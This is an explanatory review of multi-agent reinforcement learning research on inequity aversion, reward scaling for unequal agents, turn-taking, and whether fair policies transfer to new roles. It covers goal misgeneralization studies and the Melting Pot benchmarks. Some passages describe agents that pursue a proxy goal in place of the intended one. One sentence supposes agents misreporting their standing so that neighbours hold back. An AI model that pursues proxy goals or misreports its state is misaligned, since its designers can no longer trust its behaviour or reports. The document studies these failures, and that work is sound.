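In Harvest, inequity aversion failed badly when the agents could see the true rewards. An average total of −1,935 is possible only if they spent much of their time fining each other. The 95% confidence interval is plus or minus 4,576, so the average depends heavily on a few disastrous runs. Even so, the result is very different from the sustainable groups that Hughes and colleagues reported. The two experiments used different maps, group sizes and learning algorithms, so the new result doesn't refute the original, but it shows that envy can lead to a destructive feud when agents lose little by punishing each other.

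Predicting rewards avoided the feud, partly because the chosen settings had a weaker penalty for being behind. The group earned slightly more than selfish agents did, but its lowest earner got almost nothing. Agents that ignored the others and only had their own reward rescaled had both a higher total reward (302) and a higher lowest reward (31). There is little evidence that inequity aversion made agents fairer in this version of Harvest.

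How well the look-ahead worked also depended on how much of the map the agents could see. In the main experiments they saw the whole map, whereas the agents of Hughes and colleagues saw only a 15-by-15 window. When Mohamed and colleagues used a window that size in Cleanup, inequity-averse agents with the look-ahead earned nothing without a memory and a total of about 400 with one. The reward predictions remained accurate, but the critic's value estimates were wrong for positions in parts of the map that the agent couldn't see. Agents that saw the true rewards also earned nothing with the look-ahead, compared with a total of 573 without it.

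In another test, two of the five agents in Cleanup valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. An agent that predicts rewards from its own experience can't detect this difference. But none of the methods divided the apples to account for it, even when the agents could see the true rewards. The two agents ate about as many apples as the others, so they got about twice the reward.

### Taking turns at the costly job

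The third game in the study, Escape Room, shows why equality within an episode may not be enough. Each of five agents can stay put, pull a lever or go to the door. Pulling the lever gives an agent a reward of −1. If at least three agents pull it in the same step, the door opens and each agent at the door receives 10. The best possible total is therefore 2 × 10 − 3 = 17, with three agents pulling the lever and two at the door.

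Selfish agents never learned to open the door reliably, while inequity-averse agents reached a total reward of 17, with or without access to the true rewards. But the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode and lost 1 each time, while the other two always escaped. The traces restart with each episode, so the inequity penalty doesn't reflect who took the loss in the previous one.

Mohamed and colleagues addressed this with a ledger that records each agent's average reward over many episodes. If an agent has been ahead of the others, the program reduces the value of its new gains. With the ledger, all five agents escaped in some episodes, and even the lowest earner averaged about 1.3 per episode. The total fell to about 13, roughly a quarter below the maximum.

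The loss came from poor coordination. Each agent pulled the lever in the first step with a probability of about 0.35, apparently without regard to what the others were doing. The chance that exactly three of the five pull is then

$$10 \times 0.35^3 \times 0.65^2 \approx 0.18$$

The door stayed closed when too few agents pulled the lever, and the group gave up more reward than necessary when too many did. Giving the agents a shared record of true rewards made little difference, so they probably lacked a way to agree on whose turn it was. Taking turns was possible only because every agent could pull the lever or leave through the door equally well.

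## Does inequity aversion still work when one agent is stronger?

A penalty for being ahead (weight β) can make an agent share even if it permanently holds all the power, because the penalty doesn't depend on which roles the agent has played or expects to play. However, the penalty must be large enough and the agents' rewards must be comparable. When some agents earn more than others for the same behaviour, the usual formula can undermine cooperation because it counts that difference as inequity. Measuring each agent's reward against its own range removes much of this problem, but can also stop the formula from detecting a lasting inequality.

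### How much guilt a dictator needs

Suppose a dictator divides a pie of 1 and keeps a share x of at least ½. The recipient gets 1 − x, so the dictator is ahead by 2x − 1, and its Fehr–Schmidt utility is

$$U = x - \beta(2x - 1)$$

Keeping more raises U when β is below ½ and lowers it when β is above ½, the same threshold as in the earlier example with a pie of 10.

| β | U if it keeps half | U if it keeps three quarters | U if it keeps everything |
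|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

A dictator with β = 0.3 keeps the whole reward, and one with β = 0.6 splits it equally. Neither would give away more than half, because that would reduce its own reward and leave it with less than the other agent.

U does not depend on the past or the future, so two dictators with the same β choose the same split, even if one spent half its training as a recipient and the other never did. When the dictator's role is permanent, the incentive to share that comes from taking turns disappears, but the incentive from inequity aversion is just as strong.

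The threshold of ½ applies to two agents. With N agents, the formula averages the gaps over the N − 1 others, and the dictator shares only if

$$\beta > \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With four recipients, for example, a gift of one unit narrows the dictator's gap with the recipient by 2 and with each of the other three by 1. The average gap falls by 5/4, so the dictator gives only if β is above 0.8. With nine recipients, β has to be above 0.9. A designer who tested a guilty dictator with one recipient might therefore find that it stopped sharing in a larger group.

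The threshold falls if the recipient gets more than the dictator gives up. If the recipient gets k units for each unit given up, giving is worthwhile when β is above 1/(1 + k), which is ¼ for k = 3.

### Why β = 0.05 may be enough

Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with β = 0.05, a tenth of the threshold for sharing in the two-player dictator game. But that threshold applies to a single comparison. Their agents compare reward traces, so the penalty for an unmatched apple recurs over many steps and adds up to β/(1 − γλ), where λ sets how quickly a trace fades.

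For an agent that chooses between keeping an apple and giving it away, the difference in the gap is 2, as in the dictator game. Giving is better when

$$\beta > \frac{1 - \gamma\lambda}{2}$$

Hughes and colleagues don't report λ, so nobody can calculate the threshold for their agents exactly. Two later studies with the same kind of penalty do report it. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020) uses λ = 0.95, also with β = 0.05. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026), which studies unequal agents, uses λ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99. The table uses γ = 0.99 for both.

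| λ | Total penalty for one unmatched apple at β = 0.05 | β needed for sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.055 |
| 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.030 |

At β = 0.05, an agent would share if λ were 0.95 and keep everything if λ were 0.9. Discounting the later penalties raises the thresholds slightly, to 0.034 for λ = 0.95 and 0.059 for λ = 0.9, but doesn't change this result. The penalties also stop when an episode ends, so they have less effect on apples eaten near the end. Whether a given β leads an agent to share therefore depends on λ and γ.

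### The apples games

Hughes and colleagues also tested their agents in three small games modelled on dictator experiments with people. Two agents are in separate rooms and can affect each other only through a button. An episode ends when the agents have collected all the apples. The last column of the table gives the weight that a Fehr–Schmidt agent would need in order to press the button if it compared only the final totals.

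| Game | Apples at the start | Who has the button | What the button does | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate apples | All in the left room | Left agent | Moves the left agent's remaining apples to the right room | β above ½ |
| Give apples | Twice as many in the left room | Left agent | Adds apples to the right room at no cost to the left agent | Any β above 0 |
| Take apples | Twice as many in the left room | Right agent | Removes the left agent's remaining apples | Any α above 0 |

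A selfish agent has no reason to press any of these buttons, and the ordinary A3C agents behaved accordingly. Agents with a guilt penalty pressed the button significantly more often in Give apples and in Dictate apples, where pressing could only reduce their own reward. Agents with an envy penalty (weight α) pressed it in Take apples, although this gained them no apples.

Dictate apples provides the closest early evidence on whether inequity aversion works when one agent is always stronger. The right agent can't refuse, punish or withdraw, so the left agent isn't sharing to avoid retaliation. That leaves the guilt penalty as the only plausible cause of the sharing. In the ultimatum games with Q-learners, by contrast, the responder's refusals could explain the fair offers.

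The result shows less about how much the left agent gave. The button moves only the apples that remain, so the split depends on when the agent presses it. If the left agent starts with 20 apples, pressing after eating 10 gives each agent 10, while pressing after eating 19 gives the other agent only one, but both would count as a press.

In Take apples, an envious agent can waste most of the apples. Suppose the left agent starts with 20 apples and the right agent with 10. If the right agent presses at once, it still gets its 10, but the left agent gets nothing and the total falls from 30 to 10. An agent that has envy but no guilt doesn't mind being 10 ahead. An agent that disliked being ahead as well as behind could wait until its neighbour had eaten 10 apples and then press, which would make the two equal but still waste 10 apples.

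One reviewer of the paper by Hughes and colleagues doubted that its experiments showed a general benefit beyond "selected games in selected settings". The reviewer later raised the paper's score after agreeing that the method could apply to many problems. But the doubt was reasonable for groups of unequal agents, which the main experiments didn't include.

### What makes an agent stronger

Demir and colleagues tested such groups. They call a social dilemma asymmetric if the agents' rewards differ for any of four outcomes: mutual cooperation, mutual defection, exploiting a cooperator and being exploited. One agent therefore need not be better off in every outcome. In a Prisoner's Dilemma they take from an earlier experiment, mutual cooperation gives one player 10 and the other 13, while mutual defection gives the first player 7 and the second 6.

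The reviewed studies found that people cooperate less in unequal dilemmas than in equal ones, but the findings differ on which players are responsible. Several studies found that disadvantaged players defect more often, while another found that players with high rewards were particularly unlikely to cooperate.

Demir and colleagues built unequal versions of two games. In Coins, a red agent and a blue agent collect coins of both colours. In the standard version, an agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The agents cooperate by collecting only coins of their own colour.

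Their version of Harvest has ten agents, and the beam removes the targeted agent from the game for 25 steps instead of fining it. Agents cooperate by leaving apples alone where few remain.

In each game, they varied either the rewards or the effects of the agents' actions:

- **Unequal rewards in Coins.** A coin is worth 1.5 to one agent and 0.5 to the other. The high-reward agent loses 3 when the other agent takes its coin, and the low-reward agent loses 1.
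- **Unequal effects in Coins.** Coins are worth the same to both agents. But when one of them, the "spawn-biased" agent, takes the other's coin, only coins of its own colour appear for the next 25 steps.
- **Unequal rewards in Harvest.** Apples are worth 1.5 to five agents and 0.5 to the other five.
- **Unequal beams in Harvest.** Apples are worth the same to everyone, but five agents have a beam that covers a wider area.

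An agent with higher rewards isn't necessarily more powerful. In Coins with unequal rewards, the low-reward agent can do three times as much damage per stolen coin as its high-reward partner. The ability to bias the colour of new coins can also backfire. When neither agent had a social penalty, the spawn-biased agent stole coins, so the next coins to appear were all of its own colour. The other agent took most of them, and the spawn-biased agent ended up with less. Only the wide beam gives some agents a clear advantage in what they can do to others, and even their targets can shoot back, so no agent here has complete power over another.

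### How the usual penalties went wrong

Demir and colleagues compared selfish agents with agents that had either an inequity-averse reward or a social value orientation with a target angle of 45° (equal rewards). Each agent trained its own deep Q-network. They ran each experiment ten times.

The 45° target may have been a weak choice even for equal agents. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) trained populations of 30 equally able agents and drew five for each game. In Cleanup, groups with a 45° target earned a total of about 1, selfish groups earned −10, and groups with a 90° target, which favours the others' reward entirely, earned 564. In the paper's version of Harvest, the totals were 666 for the 45° groups, 588 for the selfish groups and 1,553 for the 90° groups.

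McKee and colleagues chose the penalty's weight by testing it on agents with the 90° target, so the 45° agents might have done better with another weight. But even among the 90° agents, a small share collected most of the reward.

With unequal rewards in Coins, selfish agents took every coin they could, and their average reward fell to about zero. For example, suppose four coins appear, two of each colour, and each agent takes one of each. The high-reward agent earns 3 and loses 3, and the low-reward agent earns 1 and loses 1, so both end up with zero. If both had cooperated, they would have kept the 3 and the 1. Mutual defection therefore gives both agents the same total, while mutual cooperation gives one agent three times as much as the other.

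The inequity-averse agents cooperated somewhat more than the selfish ones, but Demir and colleagues report that the method struggled with the asymmetry, especially for the high-reward agent. A rough calculation with their settings (α = 0.05, β = 0.1 and γλ = 0.891) suggests two reasons. While the high-reward agent is ahead, each of its own coins earns it 1.5 in reward but leads to about 1.38 in later guilt penalties, so it gains little by collecting them. The low-reward agent also has more incentive to steal. A stolen coin earns it only 0.5 directly, but also narrows the gap by 3.5, which avoids about 1.6 in envy penalties.

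Inequity aversion also failed in Harvest with unequal rewards, where the low-reward agents stopped moving and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the large penalty the low-reward agents received for falling behind.

Suppose all ten agents in Harvest behave identically, each picking one apple every ten steps on average. With the α = 3 and β = 0.05 used in that game, a low-reward agent earns 0.05 per step and loses about 1.5 to the envy penalty, while a high-reward agent earns 0.15 per step and loses about 0.03 to the guilt penalty. Nearly all of the inequity penalty falls on the agents that already earn less, even though all ten cooperate equally well.

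But a low-reward agent would do better under this penalty by picking apples than by standing still, since each apple it picks narrows the gap. Standing still looks more like a failure to learn. The penalty is about 30 times as large as the agent's own reward and varies with what the richer agents do, which may have made the small benefit of picking an apple too hard to detect.

The agents with a social value orientation did better in this game, but some of them became aggressive. Low-reward and high-reward agents fired successful shots equally often, yet the high-reward agents spent more time out of the game. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were targeting the high-reward ones, because removing a rich agent brings the ratio of rewards closer to the target. If all ten agents picked equal numbers of apples, the reward angle would be about 65° for a low-reward agent and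 32° for a high-reward one, so both would be off target, the low-reward agents by more.

When some agents had wider beams than others, inequity aversion made the group more peaceful and more productive than selfish play did. It also widened the gap between the wide-beam agents and the standard ones in rewards, peace and how long the apples lasted. Demir and colleagues found this wider gap by measuring each type of agent separately, since group totals alone would not have shown it.

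### Comparing each agent with its own range

Demir and colleagues changed the penalties in three ways. The most important change is that agents no longer compare raw traces. The program first places each agent's trace between the lowest and highest values that the agent has reached so far:

$$\hat{e}_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

The result is 0 when the agent is doing as badly as it ever has and 1 when it is doing as well as it ever has. The agents still receive their ordinary rewards, and only the social penalty uses the scaled traces. If high-reward and low-reward agents pick apples equally well, both are at the same point in their own range and neither receives a penalty.

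They illustrate the idea with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each year in prison is a reward of −1. Prisoner A has a clean record, but Prisoner B has a previous conviction, which adds five years to B's sentence whatever either of them does.

| | Years as rewards (A, B) | Scaled (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1, −6 | 0.67, 0.67 |
| A cooperates, B defects | −3, −5 | 0, 1 |
| A defects, B cooperates | 0, −8 | 1, 0 |
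| Both defect | −2, −7 | 0.33, 0.33 |

For example, B's possible rewards run from −8 to −5, so −6 is two thirds of the way up. When B betrays A, B is still two years worse off than A in raw rewards, so it receives an envy penalty while exploiting its partner. In scaled rewards, B is at the top of its range and A is at the bottom.

We can see how scaling changes each prisoner's incentives by applying the Fehr–Schmidt penalties to this table. The next table shows how much each prisoner gains by defecting when the other cooperates. A positive number means defecting is better.

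| Comparison used for the penalty | Gain for A | Gain for B |
|---|---|---|
| None (selfish) | 1 | 1 |
| Raw rewards | 1 − 3β | 1 + 3α |
| Scaled rewards | 1 − β | 1 − β |

With raw rewards, envy makes B more likely to defect. At α = 1, it raises B's gain from defecting from 1 to 4. Scaling removes this incentive completely, as Demir and colleagues intended.

Scaling the rewards also makes guilt less effective on A, the better-off prisoner. With raw rewards, a β above ⅓ is enough to stop A from betraying B, but with scaled rewards, β must be above 1. At β = 0.5, scaling would turn A from a cooperator into a defector. The paper doesn't discuss this side effect, although its next change can compensate for it.

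### Heavier weights and local information

That change gives each agent its own multiplier, φ, on the social penalty, so an agent with φ = 6 has weights of 6α and 6β. The multiplier is meant to hold agents with a greater effect on the game to a stricter social standard. In the prisoner example, a large enough φ for A would raise its guilt weight above 1 and restore its reason to cooperate.

The designer chooses φ to suit the game and the degree of asymmetry. With inequity aversion in Harvest, φ was 6 for high-reward and wide-beam agents and 4 for low-reward and standard ones. In Coins with unequal rewards, it was 12 for the high-reward agent and 4 for the low-reward agent.

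The unequal-effects version of Coins shows how hard these weights can be to choose. The spawn-biased agent's φ was 8, and the standard agent's was 13.5. The stated principle would give the spawn-biased agent the heavier weight, since it has the action with the larger effect. Its lower weight makes sense because it ends up worse off when both agents are selfish, but a designer couldn't learn that from the rules alone. Demir and colleagues suggest that agents might learn the weights during training instead.

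The multiplier raises envy as well as guilt. In Harvest, a high-reward agent had an envy weight of 18 and a guilt weight of 0.3, although these weights apply to gaps scaled to at most 1. Holding strong agents to a stricter standard would ordinarily mean giving them more guilt. Raising their envy too makes them more sensitive to falling behind, which could give them more reason to attack others, but the experiments found no such effect.

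The third change removes the assumption that every agent knows how all the others are doing. An agent in Harvest sees only an 11-by-11 area around itself. It learns the scaled trace of any agent in view directly. For an agent out of view, it copies the most recent estimate held by an agent it can see. Information therefore spreads as agents meet, and the average age of the estimates soon became low. In Coins, each agent sees the whole grid, so this change has no effect.

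Copying estimates works only if agents report them truthfully. Demir and colleagues' program passes on the true values, but an independently designed agent might benefit from reporting that it is doing badly, since neighbours penalised for doing better than others would then hold back.

### Results with all three changes

The revised methods did better than the originals in all four games. The table covers inequity aversion, and the results for social value orientation were broadly similar.

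| Game | Original inequity aversion | With all three changes |
|---|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | Some cooperation, but less success with the high-reward agent | Both agents collected only their own coins, and learned to do so sooner |
| Coins, unequal effects | Better than selfish play | Full cooperation, reached much sooner |
| Harvest, unequal rewards | Low-reward agents stopped moving | Both types picked apples and attacked each other less |
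| Harvest, unequal beams | More peaceful than selfish play, but a wider gap between the types | Still more peaceful, and no gap between the types |

The revised social value orientation also stopped the low-reward agents in Harvest from singling out richer ones.

The improvements were consistent over ten runs per method, but the experiments always made all three changes together, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from scaling, from φ or from tuning an extra parameter for each type of agent. The original methods had one set of weights for all agents, though Demir and colleagues did search for good values and checked that both methods beat selfish learning in Harvest with equal agents.

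### Does scaling excuse inequality?

One objection is that scaling builds the existing inequality into the definition of fairness. In Coins with unequal rewards, the cooperative outcome gives one agent three times as much as the other, and the scaled penalty treats these rewards as equal. The experiments didn't measure how evenly total reward was split between the agents, so a lasting gap wouldn't have counted against the method.

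Demir and colleagues reply that their goal is mutual cooperation in which each agent does as well as its own range allows, not equal income. They argue that enforcing raw equality can make agents defect. The Coins example supports them, since the equal outcome there is the one in which both agents steal and earn nothing.

The reply is convincing when the inequality comes from outside the game. Neither prisoner can change B's five extra years, so penalising either of them for the difference would achieve nothing. The reply is much less convincing when the stronger agent causes the inequality.

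If the scaled penalty were applied to a permanent dictator that keeps 9 out of 10 in every round, the dictator would receive no guilt penalty, however large β is. Both agents' traces start at 0 and keep rising, so each is always at its highest point so far. Both scaled traces therefore equal 1, and the gap between them is 0. The formula measures what the recipient has received so far, not what it could have received, so a recipient that has only ever been given 1 out of 10 appears to be doing as well as possible.

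The outcome would differ if the two agents had first taken turns as dictator. With γλ = 0.9 and shares of 9 and 1, each agent's trace would peak at about 52. If one agent then became the permanent recipient, its trace would settle at 10, or 19% of its peak, while the dictator's would reach a new high. The scaled gap would be about 0.8, so the dictator would receive a guilt penalty. Past roles can therefore matter with scaling, which isn't true of the plain formula. Nobody has tested this, and it would work only if the program kept the old peaks after the roles became fixed. β would also still have to be large because the scaled gap can't exceed 1.

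Demir and colleagues motivate their approach with progressive taxation, in which people who earn more contribute more. Giving advantaged agents a larger φ only partly resembles this, because taxes depend on actual incomes, whereas φ multiplies a gap between scaled rewards. If a rich agent and a poor one are both at the top of their ranges, the gap is 0 and the rich agent is not penalized at any φ.

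Letting agents give each other rewards might be a better way to combine cooperation with a fairer division. In Coins with unequal rewards, the low-reward agent's restraint saves its partner 3 per coin, while the partner's restraint saves it only 1, so the agent that earns less also contributes more. The high-reward agent could give up some of its reward in return. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* describes a game in which one agent can leave through a door only if another pulls a lever. The second agent gains nothing by pulling it, so the first has to learn to reward it for doing so. However, the first agent shares its reward because it needs the second agent's help, and a dictator has no such reason to share because it needs nothing from its recipient.

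### Trained in the unequal game

In both the apples games and the experiments of Demir and colleagues, agents trained with the inequality already in place, so neither tests whether a policy learned in an equal game transfers to an unequal one. Hughes and colleagues' left agent learned to press its button in the game where it held all the apples, with the guilt penalty active throughout. In Demir and colleagues' games, the wide-beam agents had their beams during training, and the high-reward agents received their higher rewards. Testing the original methods with equal agents showed that the same α and β could work there, but it didn't involve moving a trained policy into an unequal game.

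The penalty is part of the training reward, but designers usually deploy the policy. If the agent continues to learn with the penalty in place, it can learn to share in a new position of power, provided β is large enough. If learning has stopped, the agent can only apply what it learned before, perhaps in games where no agent could take everything.

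## Do fair policies carry over to partners and positions not met in training?

A policy that is fair in training may stay fair when its agent gains lasting power, but the designer can't tell from its behaviour in training whether it will. An agent can share for several reasons, and they all produce the same behaviour while the roles rotate. The experiments closest to this question put trained agents among unfamiliar partners or changed their preferences. Cooperation survived some of these changes but not others, and no experiment moved a trained agent into a permanently stronger role.

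### Three reasons to share

Suppose two agents repeatedly divide a pie of 10 and regularly swap roles. The weaker agent can refuse an offer, and the stronger one always offers 5. It could have any of these reasons:

- It values equal outcomes, as an agent with a large enough guilt penalty (weight β) does.
- It expects to be in the weak role again and wants its partner to be generous then.
- It fears retaliation, because its partner can refuse the offer.

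The last two reasons are both selfish and depend on how the partner might respond, but they differ in when it can. A partner that can refuse can influence the agent in every round, but one that can retaliate only after the roles swap cannot influence an agent that stays in the strong role.

The table shows what the stronger agent would do if each reason for sharing were its only one. The first row assumes that β is large enough to make sharing worthwhile, and the second assumes that agents swap the strong role often enough in training to do so.

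| Reason for sharing | Roles rotate, partner can refuse | Strong role fixed, partner can refuse | Strong role fixed, partner can't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values equal outcomes | Shares | Shares | Shares |
| Expects the weak role again | Shares | Stops sharing | Stops sharing |
| Fears retaliation | Shares | Shares enough to avoid refusal | Stops sharing |

An agent in the strong role may share because it is averse to inequity, because it will later be in the weak role, or because its partner could retaliate. A designer can't tell these reasons apart by watching the agents only while the roles rotate. Keeping an agent in the strong role shows whether it shares only because the roles will switch. Testing whether it shares only to avoid retaliation requires a partner that can't respond, as in the dictator game.

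### What a frozen policy can notice

These predictions assume that the agent adapts to its new position. A trained policy may not, because training gives it a rule for acting but not the reason the rule earned reward. A frozen policy, which no longer learns, keeps responding the same way to the same observations.

Suppose a frozen policy observes only its current role and offers 5 whenever it is the proposer. If its owner makes it the permanent proposer, it observes nothing new, so it keeps offering 5, even if it learned to share only because it swapped roles during training.

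A policy could behave differently if it also observed how many rounds in a row it had held its role. If the agents alternated throughout training, this number was always 1. A value of 50 would then be new, and because training never rewarded or penalised any behaviour at that value, it's hard to predict what the policy would do. If training did include games in which one agent kept the strong role for 50 rounds and its partner couldn't respond, a selfish agent would have learned to keep everything in those games. After freezing, it would do the same whenever it recognised one.

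Even with frozen weights, a recurrent network can act differently in its twentieth round as proposer than in its first, because its memory carries information from one step to the next.

An agent that continues to learn can drop a habit that no longer pays. As an illustration, take a Q-learner with γ = 0 that has learned in the ultimatum game that even splits earn 5 and that responders always refuse when it tries to keep everything. Its Q-values are therefore 5 for sharing and 0 for keeping everything. Its owner then removes the responder's veto, so keeping everything now earns 10. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, each attempt moves the second Q-value a tenth of the way towards 10:

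$$Q_n = 10\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

After seven attempts, the value is 5.2 and the agent prefers to keep everything. If it tries keeping everything once in a hundred rounds, it stops sharing after about 700 rounds. A 100-round test would probably miss the change, and a copy that no longer learns would share indefinitely.

If the agent's reward still included a guilt penalty with β = 0.6, keeping everything would be worth only 4 and the agent would continue to share.

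### Keeping the skill but pursuing the wrong goal

A policy can also fail to carry over because it learned a different goal from the one its designer intended. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies agents that remain skilled in an unfamiliar setting but pursue a goal other than the one their training rewarded. It distinguishes this from a failure of capability, in which the agent does nothing sensible. For example, a proposer that makes random offers after its role becomes permanent has lost its skill, whereas one that finds the smallest offer its partner will accept is still skilled but isn't pursuing fairness.

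Langosco and colleagues' best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent passes enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

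Going right and getting the coin had always happened together, so the agent couldn't learn from the reward which of them mattered. Fair offers and accepted offers can coincide in the same way. If responders refuse anything below 5 out of 10, an agent with a guilt penalty might learn to offer an equal split or to offer the least its partner will accept. Under either rule it offers 5 in training, but under the second it would offer almost nothing to a partner that accepts everything.

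Langosco and colleagues argue that this kind of failure requires two conditions. Training must be varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and some other goal must match the intended one in training but diverge from it later. They expect agents to pick up substitute goals that are easier to learn or bring more frequent rewards. Avoiding refusals may be easier to learn than comparing everyone's rewards over time, though nobody has tested this.

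Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues suggests that agents could keep sharing even when it no longer serves its original purpose. In Keys and Chests, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. The researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests. The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless and collecting them delayed its reward.

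An agent that learned to share only to avoid refusals might likewise keep sharing after its partner loses the power to refuse. This would also be a mistake under its selfish training reward, though the designer might welcome it. But relying on it would be risky, since the reward gives the agent no reason to share in that case and further learning could remove the behavior.

#### Inferring a goal from behaviour

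Langosco and colleagues also formalise how an observer can infer an agent's goal from what it does. If τ is a record of the agent's behaviour and R is a possible goal, then

$$P(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,P(R)$$

In words, a goal becomes more plausible if it made the observed behaviour likely and if it was plausible to begin with.

We can apply this to the three reasons for sharing. Suppose they are equally plausible at first, and each gives a 95% chance of the behaviour in the table and a 5% chance of the opposite. Seeing the agent share while the roles rotate leaves each reason at one third. Seeing it share once when it has a fixed strong role and its partner can't respond raises the first reason to

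$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.05 + 0.05} \approx 90\%$$

This leaves out habit. Langosco and colleagues' definition allows for it by comparing goal-directed agents with "devices", which are policies that don't optimise anything. If we add a device that shares out of habit and treat it as equally plausible at first, the same observation raises the probability of the first reason to only 47.5%, and habit is just as likely. So when a frozen policy shares, that is weak evidence that it values equality, especially if it can't tell from its observations that its position has changed.

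#### Adding the right situations to training

One remedy is to train on situations where the two goals call for different behavior. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In a maze game, a little variety helped less. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner and then let the cheese appear anywhere in a small region around that corner. The agent still relied on the location until the region was quite large.

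*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training on situations that reveal a wrong goal may not be enough if they are rare. Standard training maximises average reward, and in practice it finds only an approximately best policy. A policy with the wrong goal would then lose very little reward on average, so training may not remove it.

A dictator with β = 0.6, for instance, loses only 0.1 in utility by keeping a whole pie of 1 instead of splitting it equally. If the agent is the dictator in only 1% of its training games, keeping the whole pie every time lowers its average utility by just 0.001. In CoinRun, by contrast, an agent that misses the coin loses the level's entire reward, which may be one reason why 2% was enough.

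The paper's alternative is to minimise the largest expected regret, where regret is the difference between the best reward available in a situation and the reward the policy gets. The dictator's regret is 0.1 however rarely the situation occurs, so it still counts in training. The paper proves that, in its formal setting, a policy that approximately minimises the largest expected regret avoids this failure. In grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on randomly varied levels, but they didn't always find the policy described in the theory.

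Both remedies teach the agent to pursue its training reward more reliably, which helps only if that reward includes fairness. If an agent rewarded only for its own payoff continues to give away 5 out of 10 as a permanent dictator, its regret is 5, so a method that minimises regret would train it to stop sharing.

The order of training may also matter, for instance if an agent first learns with rotating roles and then trains further in the strong role. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how successive training stages shape behaviour in new settings, which it describes as still comparatively poorly understood. It covers agents trained with over 100 pipelines, each tested in over 250 unfamiliar environments, and aims to predict an agent's behaviour from its training history.

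### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

A transfer test trains a policy in one setting and measures it in another. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced a large collection of such tests. Researchers train a group of agents in a game, freeze their policies and place them in the same game with "background" agents not met in training. The first version had 21 games and about 85 test scenarios.

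In some scenarios the tested agents are in the majority, and in others they are visitors to an established population. A third kind of scenario fills every position with copies of one tested agent, to test what would happen if everyone behaved as it does. This resembles the V(x, x) term in Alger and Weibull's account of morality, which is the payoff to a strategy when everybody uses it.

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version that maximised the group's average reward. Every agent trained for a billion steps. In Stag Hunt and a coordination game called Bach or Stravinsky, the prosocial versions of two of the algorithms did about as well in self-play as the selfish versions. But with unfamiliar partners, they scored closer to agents that act at random. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them, much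 as a free rider can exploit guilty agents in Cleanup.

Prosocial training wasn't always a disadvantage. In Melting Pot's version of Cleanup, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

In a game about chemical reactions, agents using one algorithm did well in self-play and in the other scenarios but poorly with copies of themselves. Some had specialised in one job and relied on others to do the rest, even though each agent played a randomly chosen position in every training episode.

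#### What the scores measure

The main score in Melting Pot is the average reward of the tested agents, so an agent can raise its score by taking more from its partners. Leibo and colleagues also suggest measuring how equal the rewards of the m background agents are:

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|r_i - r_j|}{2m\sum_i r_i}$$

Here r is an agent's reward, with negative rewards counted as 0. If every background agent gets the same positive reward, E is 1.

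This measure doesn't detect inequality between the tested agent and its partners. If a tested agent takes 90 out of 100 and leaves 5 to each of two background agents, E is 1 because the background agents' rewards are equal. Prosocial agents usually didn't reduce equality among the background agents. The exception was a version of the game of Chicken, where prosocial agents greatly increased the background agents' average reward but made those rewards slightly less equal. Leibo and colleagues think this was because not every background agent found a prosocial partner to exploit.

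#### Games with distinct roles

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the collection to over 50 games and 250 scenarios, and added full support for roles, which can have their own observations and actions. This makes the collection much more relevant to unequal power, but each benchmark agent kept one role throughout training and testing.

The first version therefore rotated positions but fully supported only symmetric games. The second has distinct roles, but its benchmark agents stayed in the roles they had learned. A search found no study that trained a policy with rotating roles, froze it and then assigned the strong role permanently, whether or not the policy received information about the change. Zheng and colleagues studied a related subject with Q-learners, but those agents had fixed roles from the start.

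One scenario in Melting Pot 2.0 puts agents in a weaker position. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 players grow berries of three colours. A player gets a reward of 2 for eating its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripen faster when more plants have the same colour, so the group benefits from settling on one. The scenario places four players that prefer red among twelve background agents that plant green.

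The visitors do better if they give in. Berries ripen three times as fast when all the plants are green as they do with an even mix of colours. A red-loving player gets 1 per green berry, compared with an average of 1.33 per berry from the mix, but the faster ripening more than makes up for this. The scenario tests whether a minority can adapt to other players' preferences, not whether a stronger agent would consider a weaker one.

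The benchmark scores also need careful interpretation. Agapiou and colleagues scale most results so that random behaviour gets about 0 and an agent trained directly on the test gets about 1. All the algorithms appeared to do well in Coins only because random behaviour is disastrous there. When the researchers watched the agents play, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

#### Larger groups and new places

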